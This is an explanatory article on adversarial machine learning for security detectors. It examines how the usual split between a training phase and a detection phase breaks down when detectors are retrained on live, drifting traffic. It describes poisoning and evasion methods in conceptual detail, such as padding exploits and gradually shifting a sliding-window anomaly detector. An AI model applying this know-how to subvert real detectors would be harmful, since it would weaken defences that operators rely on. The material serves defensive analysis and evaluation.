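# The assumption of separate training and detection phases in adversarial models of learned detectors, and what changing traffic does to it

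## Learned detectors, changing traffic and threat models

A learned detector is a program that has learned from data to label events, such as network requests or files, as benign or malicious. Examples include spam filters, malware classifiers and network intrusion detectors. Experts wrote the rules for older intrusion detectors by hand. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) explained that researchers had turned to machine learning because hand-written rules often miss new kinds of intrusion. They also warned that an adversary who can influence the training data can mis-train the program.

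Security analysts usually assume a two-phase model of learned detectors, in which training ends before detection begins and the detector stays fixed while someone attacks it. In this model, an attacker can corrupt the training data beforehand or disguise malicious inputs afterwards, and analysts can study the two attacks separately. But traffic changes, so operators retrain their detectors on data collected in use, and an attacker who keeps sending traffic can act before and after every retraining. How inaccurate the two-phase model becomes depends on how the detector takes in new data and how much of that data the attacker can supply.

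### From event to decision

A detector first turns each event into numerical features, which are measurable properties such as the length of a request or the number of times a word occurs in an email. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, used every run of three consecutive bytes in a web request. A request that begins with "GET /index" contains the runs "GET", "ET ", "T /" and so on. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256³ possible runs, or about 16.8 million. Each request becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions, and nearly all its coordinates are zero. The detector then uses the features to compute a single score for how suspicious the event is, and compares that score with a threshold to make its decision.

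Detectors differ in what their scores measure. A classifier learns from past events labeled normal or malicious, and the training algorithm picks the function that best predicts those labels. An anomaly detector learns from normal data alone, and its score measures how far a new event lies from that data. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, described this as a search for deviations from a previously learned profile of normality. A classifier needs labeled attacks and does best on attacks like those in its training data. An anomaly detector can flag a previously unseen attack, but it also flags unusual but harmless events and misses any attack that looks normal.

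How closely an attack can resemble ordinary traffic depends on the input. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns from live traffic which values each field of a web application normally receives and blocks everything else. This produces a strict rule for a field with a narrow format, but on the free-text field in the paper's tests, the learned rules could admit attacks even when nobody had tampered with the training data.

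A false positive is a benign event that the detector labels malicious. A false negative is a malicious event that it lets through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Even a low false positive rate can block many legitimate requests. At 0.1%, the setting Kloft and Laskov used, a site with a million legitimate requests a day would turn away about a thousand. The meanings of these terms depend on what a paper counts as "positive". Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, write about systems that authenticate people by their bodies or behaviour, and they call an intruder whom the system accepts a false positive.

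### Stationarity and drift

Stationarity is the assumption that future data come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Learning theory relies heavily on it. Barreno and colleagues explain that it lets an algorithm minimize error on the training set as a proxy for minimizing error on future events. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* that the assumption "rarely holds" in network traffic.

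Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data or in the relation between data and correct labels. Much of it has ordinary causes. Traffic at three in the morning differs from traffic at noon, and a computer behaves differently after someone installs a new application. Users change their habits, and services change with each new version. Zha and colleagues observe that even subtle shifts in benign traffic often sharply increase false positives.

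Website traffic is a current example. According to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of sites, bots overtook humans in June 2026, making 57.5% of webpage requests (Fortune, 2026). Thales, a French security firm, dates the crossover to 2023, and there is no standard way to measure it. The mix of bots has changed too. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) attributes 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. These figures are totals across many sites, and the change on a single server may have been larger or smaller. Still, a detector trained early in 2025 may well have learned what is normal from a different mix of visitors than it would meet in June 2026.

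Attackers also cause drift whenever they change their methods. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers began in 2005 to put their message inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from images. The spammers then added random noise to the images.

Let x be the features of an event and y its correct label. The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change. A new phone app changes P(x) because it sends the server requests with features that were rare before. P(y | x) changes when events with the same features get a different correct label, for instance when a company starts running its own scripts against a login page where scripted logins had always been attacks.

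Terminology also varies here. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses "data drift" when behaviours stay the same and only their frequency changes, and keeps "concept drift" for changes in the behaviours themselves. Zha and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. The narrower usage makes it easier to see that the correct boundary between benign and malicious traffic can move while the observed distribution of the traffic stays the same. An operator who monitors only that distribution would not notice the change.

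### Ways of keeping a detector current

A frozen model keeps the same parameters and threshold while in use. A continually updated detector changes its parameters, threshold or training set during use, and can do so on two quite different schedules.

Under periodic retraining, the system stores incoming data in a buffer, and the operator later trains a new model on them. Laishram and Phoha describe two triggers for retraining, which are that a fixed interval has passed or that the detector's performance has fallen below a set level. An update round is one cycle of collecting data, selecting and labelling them, retraining, and putting the new model into use. Under incremental updating, each new event adjusts the existing model slightly, with no separate round of training. The choice of schedule affects security because a buffer gives someone the chance to inspect the data before the model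 is trained on them, whereas updating after every event leaves no time for inspection unless the designer adds a pause.

Some approaches mix training and detection. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) contrasts retraining from scratch on each new batch with fine-tuning, which starts from the parameters already learned. Fine-tuning does not need the old data, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that adapts to recent traffic loses its ability to recognise earlier attacks.

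An updated detector also needs a rule for how long old data count. If it keeps everything, each new event weighs less than the one before. After a million requests, the next one contributes about a millionth of the average. Kloft and Laskov point out that such unlimited memory makes it harder for a detector to adjust to legitimate change. The common remedy is a sliding window, a training set of fixed size that drops an old point whenever it adds a new one. In a window of 10,000 requests, each request contributes one ten-thousandth, so the detector stays responsive to whatever data come in for as long as it runs.

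### What a threat model specifies

A threat model states what an analyst assumes about the attacker. Biggio and Roli break it into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker may want to get a malicious event past the detector while everything else runs normally, which security researchers call an integrity violation. Another may seek an availability violation, for example by causing so many errors that the operator switches the detector off. Others want information about the system or its data. Goals can also be narrow or broad. An attacker who wants to deliver one particular exploit has a harder task than one who will accept any exploit that gets through.

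The attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters of the trained model. In a white-box analysis the attacker knows all of these, and in a black-box analysis the attacker knows little beyond the detector's answers. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the model precisely at every moment. They base this on Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a security mechanism must not depend on keeping its workings secret. They also argue that an attacker who can observe traffic to the same application can train nearly the same model. Most real attackers know less than this assumption gives them, but a defence that holds under it also holds against them.

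The attacker's capability covers which data they can change or add, how much, and under what constraints. For example, disguised malware must still work as malware.

Differences in attackers' capabilities lead to two kinds of attack. Evasion changes a malicious input so that the current detector accepts it, without influencing training. Poisoning supplies data that the detector will train on, to change its later decisions. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by misspelling a telltale word, or poison it by sending messages so that the filter, once retrained on them, will treat that word as harmless. Older papers, including the one by Barreno and colleagues, call attacks such as evasion "exploratory" and attacks such as poisoning "causative".

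*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, assigns poisoning attacks to a model's training stage and evasion attacks to its deployment stage.

A few poisoned records may be enough to weaken a learned detector. In the *WAPP* experiments, the learner had 990 benign records for a user-name field. Poisoning 0.2% of the traffic, about two records, measurably weakened the rules it produced, and 0.5% broke them by the paper's criterion. The test did not filter the training data and made the poisoned requests look successful and unsuspicious, so the results show the effect of poisoning when no defence blocks it.

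Zha and colleagues assume that traffic drifts and that an adversary may exploit the drift to evade the detector, but they explicitly exclude drift that an adversary creates. Their results therefore address evasion in changing traffic, but not what happens when the attacker helps to cause the change.

### A web server's detector

Suppose an anomaly detector in front of a public web server turns each request into features and keeps the last 10,000 requests it accepted. It treats their average as "normal" and rejects any request farther from that average than a fixed radius. Each newly accepted request replaces the oldest of the 10,000, which moves the average a little. The accepted region is therefore a ball in feature space with a fixed radius and a centre that can move.

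This is close to the detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed. The simple model that Barreno and colleagues studied also adds only accepted requests to the training data, to keep arbitrary data out. This simple method can detect real attacks. Kloft and Laskov trained it on 1,000 ordinary web requests and tested it on other ordinary requests mixed with exploits from a standard penetration-testing toolkit. It caught 98.7% of the exploits, averaged over false positive rates from zero to 1%. According to *WAPP*, commercial web firewalls, including Fortinet's FortiWeb and products from F5, Imperva and Broadcom, also learn profiles from live traffic, but by more elaborate rules. Imperva's rules, for example, take into account how many different sources sent a value and over how long.

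The operator updates the detector because the site changes. Suppose the site adds a search page. Requests to it contain byte runs that were rare before, so they lie farther from the old average, and a frozen detector would keep rejecting some of them. With the sliding window, the search requests that fall inside the radius move the average closer to the new traffic, which brings more of the search requests inside. However, a legitimate request outside the radius never enters the window. If the site changes so abruptly that all the new requests fall outside, the detector cannot adapt, and someone has to intervene.

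An outsider who can only send requests cannot read or delete the stored requests, alter the radius or attach labels. Kloft and Laskov compare this to having permission to append to a file but not to overwrite it. The outsider can still map the boundary by probing, since a refusal shows that a request lay outside the ball. The outsider also has wide freedom over the content of requests. Under the web's protocol, a server should ignore any text in the body of a request that needs no body, such as a plain request for a page, but the detector still counts the bytes. Kloft and Laskov proposed filling that space with copies of ordinary requests, joined together in whatever proportions give the desired features.

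The outsider can use this freedom for evasion, by padding an exploit until it falls inside the current ball. The outsider can also use it for poisoning, by sending requests that are harmless in themselves but lie just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the exploit. Each request the detector accepts shifts the average slightly toward the exploit, and eventually the ball may include the unaltered exploit. Poisoning spread over many update rounds, in steps small enough for the detector to accept each time, is called gradual poisoning or, in some papers, a "boiling frog" attack.

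Legitimate requests meanwhile pull the average back, so the attacker's effect on it depends heavily on the attacker share ν, the fraction of the data reaching the learner that the attacker supplies. On a site that accepts 10,000 requests a day, the window spans a day, and an attacker who sends 500 of them has a share of 5%. On a site that accepts a million a day, the window spans about 14 minutes. There, 500 requests make up only 0.05% of the day's traffic, but an attacker who sends them all within those 14 minutes still supplies 5% of what the detector currently treats as normal.

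## What the two-phase model assumes, and when it is adequate

That web server acts on each accepted request, so if the request carries an exploit, the attack has already succeeded. The detector also adds the request to the 10,000 that define what it will accept next. The two-phase model cannot represent an event with both effects, because it separates the data a detector learns from and the events it judges. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, formalized the model as a game between a defender and an attacker.

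### The one-shot game

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, set out the game in three steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H, which takes a dataset and returns a detector.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures, A_T and A_E. A_T sets the distribution P_T of the training data, and A_E sets the distribution P_E of the events that the finished detector will judge.
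3. The choices play out. A training set X comes from P_T, and the algorithm turns it into a detector, f = H(X). A_E takes X and f as inputs and produces P_E. An evaluation set E comes from P_E, and the players add up the cost of the detector's decisions on it.

The total cost is Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over every event x in E with its correct label y. C assigns a cost to each combination of event, decision and correct label. Suppose C is 100 for a missed exploit, 1 for a blocked legitimate request and 0 for a correct decision. If f misses 5 exploits in E and blocks 10 legitimate requests, the total is 510. An attack that gets 20 more exploits through raises it to 2,510. The authors call this a one-shot game because it has one training run and one sum.

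The order of the steps determines who can react to whom. A_E takes f as input, so the attacker can study the finished detector before disguising anything. In some settings the attacker knows f completely, and in others can only query it and observe the answers. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), A_E may also change its distribution after each answer. A_T must finish before f exists. In Nelson's version it takes the natural distribution of the data and the learning algorithm as inputs, so a poisoner may know how the defender will train but has no detector to observe and adapt to. Once an operator retrains on data collected in use, however, a poisoner can observe each version of the detector before choosing the data for the next.

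The defender cannot react either. Nelson leaves out defenders who respond to evasion, and suggests only that future research could study retraining against an attacker who is exploiting the detector's errors.

A different order of moves can favour a different defence. Barreno and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Dalvi and others, in which the classifier predicts how a rational attacker would alter events to fool an ordinary classifier, and corrects for those alterations. This works only if the game ends there, with the attacker optimizing against the ordinary classifier and never taking the corrected one into account. If the attacker alters nothing, the corrected classifier makes some mistakes that the ordinary one would have avoided.

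In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) restate the game with learning and evaluation as two separate steps. They write the attacker's procedures as A(train) and A(eval). In their diagram, the training and evaluation sets both come from a single "true" distribution, and only the attacker's procedures can make them differ.

### Causative and exploratory attacks

The Berkeley researchers classify attacks by whether the attacker uses A_T. Causative attacks, or poisoning, use A_T, and the attacker usually then exploits the damaged detector. Exploratory attacks use only A_E. They include evading a detector, probing it for information, and some ways of disrupting it. For example, an attacker can disrupt a detector by sending obvious intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, so that the detector blocks that machine.

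The attacker's goal affects the cost function but not the sequence of moves. Whether the attack is on integrity or availability determines which errors cost the most, and whether it is narrow ("targeted") or broad ("indiscriminate") determines how many events carry a high cost. Together with the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks, these distinctions give eight classes of attack.

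Barreno and colleagues illustrate the causative integrity attack with a spammer who plans to advertise watches with the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it will let the advertisement through. Barreno and colleagues note that the main difficulty is making sure the filter retrains on the harmless messages before the campaign starts. Even this introductory example therefore depends on a retraining schedule, which the game has no symbol for.

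Some causative attacks require the attacker to coordinate actions in the training and detection phases. Newsome and others designed a "red herring" attack on Polygraph, which learned signatures for malicious programs that change their form. The attacker adds irrelevant features to every malicious sample in the defender's training data, so Polygraph makes those features a required part of the signature. The attacker then leaves them out of later samples, which no longer match. The one-shot game describes this attack well because the attacker can plan both steps in advance and needs only one training run between them.

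### What the same researchers wrote about retraining

The Berkeley group knew that many detectors keep learning. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues had already distinguished learners with an explicit training phase from "online" learners, which train continuously. They wrote that online learning weakens the stationarity assumption to allow for long-term change, but may also make causative attacks simpler. An online learner's predictions change over time, and an adversary can try to shape that change. They added that such gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

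The group's 2010 paper defines a classifier in a way that lets it alternate between training and evaluation, retraining on some or all of the old and new data. In the games that follow, however, the classifier still trains only once. The paper then gives three sentences to an iterated version, in which the players minimize their total accumulated cost and everyone knows what happened in earlier repetitions. It develops a game with many rounds only for one defence, which combines the advice of several classifiers.

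Huang and colleagues stated the limit more explicitly in a footnote. They wrote that because the game describes batch training, the attacker does not need an adaptive A(train) unless the distribution of the training data is non-stationary, in which case the defender may want to retrain periodically. If the distribution is stable and the detector is trained only once, an attacker can settle on a poisoning plan at the start, since nothing during data collection will require a new one. When the defender retrains on changing data, the attacker can observe each new detector and respond to it.

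Nelson's thesis, finished eleven months earlier, has nearly the same remark, but there an adaptive procedure is unnecessary "although" the training distribution can be non-stationary. By 2011 "although" had become "unless". Under the thesis's wording the one-shot game can tolerate changing data, but under the later wording it is no longer enough when the data changes.

Huang and colleagues called repeated retraining perhaps the most desirable and the least well-understood part of learning in adversarial settings. Retraining can help a defender because the detector may change before an attacker learns how to evade it, but it may also let an attacker build up a weak attack over many rounds. They considered the general problem of retraining securely to be open.

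### The four claims in the two-phase model

The two-phase model makes four assumptions about a detector and its surroundings. Each can fail on its own, so anyone writing a threat model should check them all.

The two-phase model assumes that the detector stays fixed during the attack, so the same f classifies every event in E. Weekly retraining violates this assumption once a week, and updating after every event violates it constantly, although the effect may be small. On the web server, 100 accepted probes replace 1% of the requests in the window, so an analysis of evasion that ignores the change will still be nearly right. But after 10,000 accepted probes with no other traffic, the window contains only the attacker's requests.

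The two-phase model also assumes that the attacker's influence on training ends before the detector goes into use. This assumption fails whenever the operator retrains on data collected while the detector is in use, even if only once a year. It still holds after retraining if the new data come from somewhere the attacker cannot reach, such as traffic that the operator's own staff generate on an isolated copy of the site.

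The two-phase model can also fail when the operator never retrains the detector. Suppose the detector's parameters stay frozen, but every week the operator resets the threshold so that 0.1% of the past week's requests would have scored above it. With a million ordinary requests, about 1,000 lie above the threshold. Now an attacker adds 1,000 harmless requests, about 0.1% of the traffic, that each score higher than any ordinary request that week. The total is 1,001,000 requests, so the new threshold leaves 1,001 above it, and 1,000 of those are the attacker's. The threshold has therefore risen above all but one of the ordinary requests, and any exploit that scores below it will get through the following week.

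The model also assumes that benign data keep the same distribution. The Berkeley researchers wrote that attackers can easily break stationarity, and called coping with this the crux of secure learning. In their game, P_T and P_E can differ as much as the attacker can make them, but nothing else makes them differ. The game assumes that users do not change their habits between training and evaluation, and that the company does not launch a new service. Whether this assumption holds depends on the traffic, so it can fail as easily for a frozen detector as for an updated one.

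Last, the model assumes that an analyst can measure the harm at one moment. Suppose a detector that retrains daily misses 60% of exploits on one day in thirty and none on the other days. A test on a randomly chosen day will probably find no problem, and the average miss rate over the month is only 2%. But an attacker who has been steering the retraining knows which day to attack. If the detector trains on a sliding window of requests, the poisoned ones drop out as newer ones arrive, so an investigator who tests the detector the day after the attack may find nothing wrong.

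The table shows how well these claims hold under different ways of updating the detector. It leaves out the claim about benign data, which depends on the traffic.

| What the operator does | Is the detector fixed during the attack? | Does influence on training end before use? | Is one measurement of harm enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | Yes | Yes | While benign traffic stays the same |
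| Resets only the threshold, using live traffic | Until the next reset | No | No |
| Retrains at intervals on data the attacker cannot reach | Until the next update | Yes | For one version at a time |
| Retrains at intervals on live traffic | Until the next update | No | No |
| Updates after every event on live traffic | No | No | No |

### Why analysts use it anyway

Much of the appeal comes from learning theory. The quantity a defender cares about is the risk, which is the expected loss on events from the true distribution P:

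R(P, f) = E[L(y, f(x))], for (x, y) drawn from P.

Here L is the loss from deciding f(x) when the correct label is y. Nobody knows P, so the learner minimizes the average loss on the N events it has:

R_N(f) = (1/N) Σ L(y, f(x)).

If the events are independent and come from P, the average loss on a held-out set also gives a good estimate of the risk. If a detector misclassifies 100 of 10,000 held-out events, its estimated error rate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If next month's events come from a different distribution, that standard error applies only to last month's traffic. Huang and colleagues note that a learner that makes such assumptions needs less data but is less robust when they fail.

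The same framework gives guarantees about poisoning. Kearns and Li (1993) studied learners that must, with high probability, reach an error rate of at most ε on new examples from the same distribution. An attacker fully controls a fraction β of the training examples. They proved that, in general, the attacker can prevent the learner from succeeding if β is at least ε/(1 + ε), and that for some kinds of learner this limit is exact. For a target error of 1%, the limit is about 0.99%, so an attacker who writes 1% of the training set can in general prevent the learner from reaching the target. The bound applies to one training set and the detector trained on it, and does not cover a detector that helps to choose its own next training set.

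Training only once also keeps the attacker's optimization manageable. According to NIST's taxonomy (2025), researchers look for the best poisoning samples by solving a bilevel problem, which is one optimization inside another. The inner problem is the defender's ordinary training run on the poisoned data. The outer problem is the attacker's search for the poisoned data that make the resulting model perform worst. For each candidate set of poisoned data, the attacker must work out what the defender would learn from it. If the detector is updated ten times, the attacker must anticipate ten training runs, each affected by the earlier ones, as well as benign traffic that has not yet arrived.

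The two-phase model also simplifies experiments. Barreno and colleagues tested attacks on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, with a public collection of 92,189 emails. They drew an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack emails that contained whole dictionaries of words. The filter learned the attack emails as spam, so it associated ordinary words with spam and rejected legitimate mail. According to Nelson's fuller account, 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, were enough to make the filter unusable. Anyone with the same emails can repeat the test without choosing how often the filter retrains, how long it keeps old mail or what the user does in the meantime. The result also applies to a filter that retrains, since the 101 emails could arrive during any round of retraining.

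Reproducibility is a weaker argument for the two-phase model than it may seem. NIST complains that results in the field routinely can't be compared because researchers use different assumptions and methods and have few reliable benchmarks, even though most of that literature already leaves out update schedules. Including them would still give experiments more ways to differ.

### NIST's two stages

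How common the two-phase assumption is remains a matter of judgement. In a broad review, NIST states that the literature "predominantly" considers attacks at either the training stage or the deployment stage. NIST gives no count, and does not claim to have covered the whole field, which has produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021.

The assumption appears in teaching material. In *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022) divide a model's life into a training phase and an inference phase, and apply this division to security detectors. They write that a poisoner needs access to the training dataset before the model trains on it, yet their abstract describes poisoning as a way to disrupt retraining. They also distinguish one-time attacks from iterative ones, in which the attacker keeps improving an attack, but this distinction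 does not account for the defender's updates.

NIST organizes its taxonomy around the same division, and treats control over training data and control over test data as separate capabilities. It says backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a hidden pattern and later puts that pattern into an input. The red herring attack seems to require both too, since the attacker adds features to training samples and removes them from later ones.

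The taxonomy covers continual updating mainly in examples. NIST notes that operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation, because the plants' signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. NIST lists this under availability attacks, although letting an attack through would be an integrity violation by NIST's own definition.

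The real incidents are more telling. NIST describes three in detail:

- Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through.
- Someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

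In all three cases, according to NIST, the attackers made their poisoned samples after the model's first release and relied on its continuous updates. Three known incidents cannot show what share of poisoning happens this way. But they are hard to reconcile with NIST's remark that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. If a detector learns from live traffic, an outsider can gain some of that control by sending it traffic.

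The two stages still make sense if they refer to a particular version of the detector rather than a period of time. A request that arrives on Tuesday belongs to the deployment stage of Tuesday's detector and may also belong to the training stage of Wednesday's. Anyone who uses NIST's labels in a threat model for an updated detector should therefore state which version each label refers to and allow the same attacker, and even the same request, to appear under both.

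### Where the model fits

The two-phase model most clearly fits a classifier that stays fixed between releases. Suppose a vendor trains a malware classifier, signs the file digitally and ships it. The customer's computer checks the signature before installing the file, and nothing the customer's machines encounter changes the classifier until the next release. An attacker who wants to get past this copy has to disguise the malware, so analysts can apply existing work on evasion without changing it.

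The model also suits attacks that are much shorter than the interval between updates. If a detector updates once every T and an attack of length d starts at a random point in that interval, the chance that an update occurs during the attack is d/T. For a ten-minute attack on a detector that retrains weekly, this is about one in a thousand. However, d has to include the attacker's preparation. If someone probes the same detector for two weeks before a ten-minute intrusion, at least two updates occur in that time, and the attacker may have influenced both. When a detector updates after every event, almost no attack is short enough for the model to be adequate.

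Successful one-shot attacks are useful evidence of weakness even when the detector changes often, because an attacker who can act over many rounds can also act in only one. If a disguised exploit gets past today's detector, the operator has a problem today, however soon the next update is due. Surviving a one-shot test is much weaker evidence that a defence works, since the same attacker might have succeeded by preparing over several rounds. One-shot tests can also exaggerate the lasting damage, because the next update may close the gap that an evader found or push the poisoned data out of the training window.

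The signature on a release shows that the file has not changed since the vendor signed it, but gives the customer no information about the training data. NIST describes how attackers can submit files to threat intelligence platforms, where the labels come from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. If the vendor trains each release on files from such a platform, the detector keeps changing between releases even though each customer's copy is fixed. The two-phase model then fits an attack on a customer's copy, but an attacker who waits for the next release can still contribute to its training data.

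## Establishing whether the detector has to be updated

An operator can prevent attackers from poisoning future versions of a detector by never updating it, but the detector then loses accuracy as the traffic changes. The loss varies so much between systems that the operator has to measure it on the detector's own traffic.

### How a random split leaks the future

The standard test of a classifier shuffles all the labeled events, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. With a year of data, the training set contains events from every month. A spam campaign that began in October has messages in both sets, so some test messages are near copies of training messages. The filter also uses what it learned from October's mail to classify September's mail, which a deployed filter could not have done in September.

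Let P_m be the distribution of events in month m. A random split over a year estimates the error on the average of P_1 to P_12 for a model trained on the same average. The operator wants R(P_m, f_t), the risk in month m of a model f_t trained only on data up to an earlier month t. The two agree if every month has the same distribution, but the operator is trying to find out whether that is true. A time-ordered split instead trains on all events before a cut-off date and tests on later events.

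In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) tested three published Android malware classifiers on about 129,000 apps that spanned three years. Papers in the field had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of malicious items a detector catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious. *TESSERACT*'s realistic tests showed that the published results were inflated.

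The researchers set three conditions for a fair test. All training apps must be older than all test apps. The benign and malicious apps in each test period must date from that period, because otherwise a classifier can score well by recognising an app's age. The share of malware in the test set must be realistic, because it affects precision. A detector that catches 90% of malware and flags 5% of benign apps has a precision of about 95% when half the test apps are malware, but only 67% when 10% are.

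TESSERACT summarizes decay over N test periods as the area under the curve of a score f, such as F1, against time:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (f(k) + f(k+1))/2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in three successive periods give an AUT of 0.75. The operator should also keep the separate scores, because the AUT alone doesn't show that the detector had become nearly useless by the third period.

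A time-ordered test needs trustworthy dates, and few malware datasets have them. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, call results on undated samples questionable because the training set almost certainly includes samples newer than some in the test set. They used KronoDroid, a dated collection of Android malware, but all five families they studied begin on 29 February 2008, months before the first Android phone went on sale. That looks more like a default value than a real date. A frozen model trains on the samples with the earliest dates, so any samples misdated this way would end up in its training set.

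### Comparing a frozen model with an updated one

A frozen model's score can fall because the model is out of date, or because the later month was simply harder. To separate the two, the operator can test a frozen and an updated model on the same month:

cost of freezing in month m = R(P_m, f_frozen) − R(P_m, f_updated).

The updated model may use only events and labels that were available before month m. *A Reliable Stream Learning Model for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin, 2026) allows for labels that arrive a month late. With that delay, the model for June can train only on events up to the end of April.

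Zha and colleagues made a similar comparison on several months of a large enterprise's external traffic from early 2026. A model trained only on the earlier traffic caught 95.0% of attacks in that period and 89.1% in the later one, a drop of 5.9 percentage points. Their updated model caught 98.1% of the later attacks, so the loss from freezing the model was larger than that drop. The frozen model missed nearly six times as many attacks as the updated one and flagged twice as many benign flows (1.6% against 0.8%). However, the updated model was trained on other traffic from the same later period. An operator has to train before a period begins, so should expect a smaller gain from updating.

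Updating also raised the false alarm rate on traffic from the earlier period, from 3.3% of benign flows with the frozen model to 19.9% with the updated one. If old traffic patterns return, as they may after a holiday season, the update could cause more false alarms than it removes.

Some systems may decay more slowly. Horchulhack and colleagues report that their intrusion detector can run for up to three months without an update or significant loss. It leaves events unclassified when its confidence is low, so a comparison with other detectors also needs to include how many events it leaves for people to examine.

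### Changes in normal traffic

Anomaly detectors learn only from normal data, so they don't depend on what past attacks looked like. But *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that they suffer more when normal behaviour changes.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an event into a few numbers and then reconstructs the event from them. Its designers train it on benign traffic to make the reconstruction error small, then use that error as the suspicion score. For an event with d features x_1 to x_d and a reconstruction x̂, the score is (1/d) Σ (x_j − x̂_j)². The network reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, so a new kind of benign request gets a high score for the same reason that an attack does.

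In *Mateen*, Alotaibi and Maffeis (2024) compared an autoencoder fixed after training with a set of autoencoders that they updated, with analysts labeling only 1% of the incoming samples. Updating improved F1 by 4.13% on a dataset with two days of training traffic and three of test traffic, and by 72.6% on another dataset, Kitsune. But Kitsune consists of nine recordings from different environments, without timestamps, and they trained on one and tested on the rest. This is closer to moving a detector to another network than to leaving it in place. Both datasets are also synthetic, so neither figure shows how fast a working network changes.

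Real traffic can change abruptly after years of stability. Han and colleagues studied a decade of traffic from decoy machines inside and outside Kyoto University's network. UDP flows made up about 1% of the total from 2006 to 2010, less than 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and more than 85% in 2014 and 2015.

The same researchers followed anomaly detectors on the logs of power-grid control devices in China for 18 weeks, from October 2021 to February 2022. Without updates to the detector, weekly false alarms on one device rose from 45 in week 1 to 1,027 in week 9 and 1,678 in week 18, because the number of users and their file transfers had changed greatly. On another device, they rose from 68 to 3,071 and then 3,103 in the same weeks. A system update around week 9 had changed the order in which that device's services started. When the researchers updated the two detectors in week 9, the week 18 counts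 were 154 and 98.

Even when a frozen detector's performance drops sharply, a given update may not recover the loss. On logs from a supercomputer, Han and colleagues' frozen detector had F1 scores of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.42 at three successive test points. They also retrained the detector once, at the first point, on its old data plus new samples. With a labeling budget of 30% of the new data, the retrained detector scored 0.74, 0.66 and 0.43, while their own method scored 0.82, 0.72 and 0.65 with the same budget. Operators should therefore test the exact update procedure they plan to use.

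### Retraining by timetable or by alarm

An operator who does update the detector can retrain it at fixed intervals or wait for a drift alarm, a program that compares recent data with older data and signals when they differ by more than a set amount. Mishra and Stamp compared both policies against no retraining. They sorted each of five malware families by date and divided it into batches of 50 samples. Retraining after every batch required 423 models in total. Retraining only after an alarm required 256, about 40% fewer, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

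*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to three kinds of alarm, using 23,190 KronoDroid samples dated up to 2020. The table gives the average results for a small neural network, with an intermediate setting for each alarm.

| When the model retrains | Average accuracy | Retraining, relative to every batch |
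|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | None |
| After every batch | 96.7% | 100% |
| When the share of outliers changes | 94.9% | Under 35% |
| When the samples form different clusters | 94.8% | About 42% |
| When a statistical test separates two batches | 93.8% | Under 31% |

The 14-point loss from freezing may understate the damage. Each task was to distinguish a changing malware family from a second family, and the same 20 samples from the second family made up half of every test set. If the frozen model classified those samples as well as the retrained models did, the whole loss was on the changing family, where it would be about 28 points. Neither figure applies directly to a malware detector, because distinguishing malware from benign apps is a different task from distinguishing two malware families.

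The researchers also tuned every model on its own test data, and they describe the resulting accuracies as an upper bound. The retrained models had a further advantage because each trained on the first 30 samples of a batch and was tested on the next 20 immediately, which assumes the first 30 were labeled as soon as they arrived.

Both malware studies also lack a comparison between the alarm and a fixed schedule that retrains equally often. If retraining after every third batch had also given about 95%, the alarm would have added nothing. An operator can easily make this comparison by replaying past data.

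The number of models doesn't reflect computing time or labeling work. The clustering alarm took by far the most computing time because it repeats its calculation for every batch, while the outlier alarm refits its own model only after it detects drift. Labeling can also take a lot of work, although an alarm that picks out the changed samples can reduce it. In the enterprise network Zha and colleagues studied, only 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows (3.2%) had drifted from one month to the next. On one power-grid device, Han and colleagues' method selected about 200 log entries, which an operator labeled and explained in half an hour.

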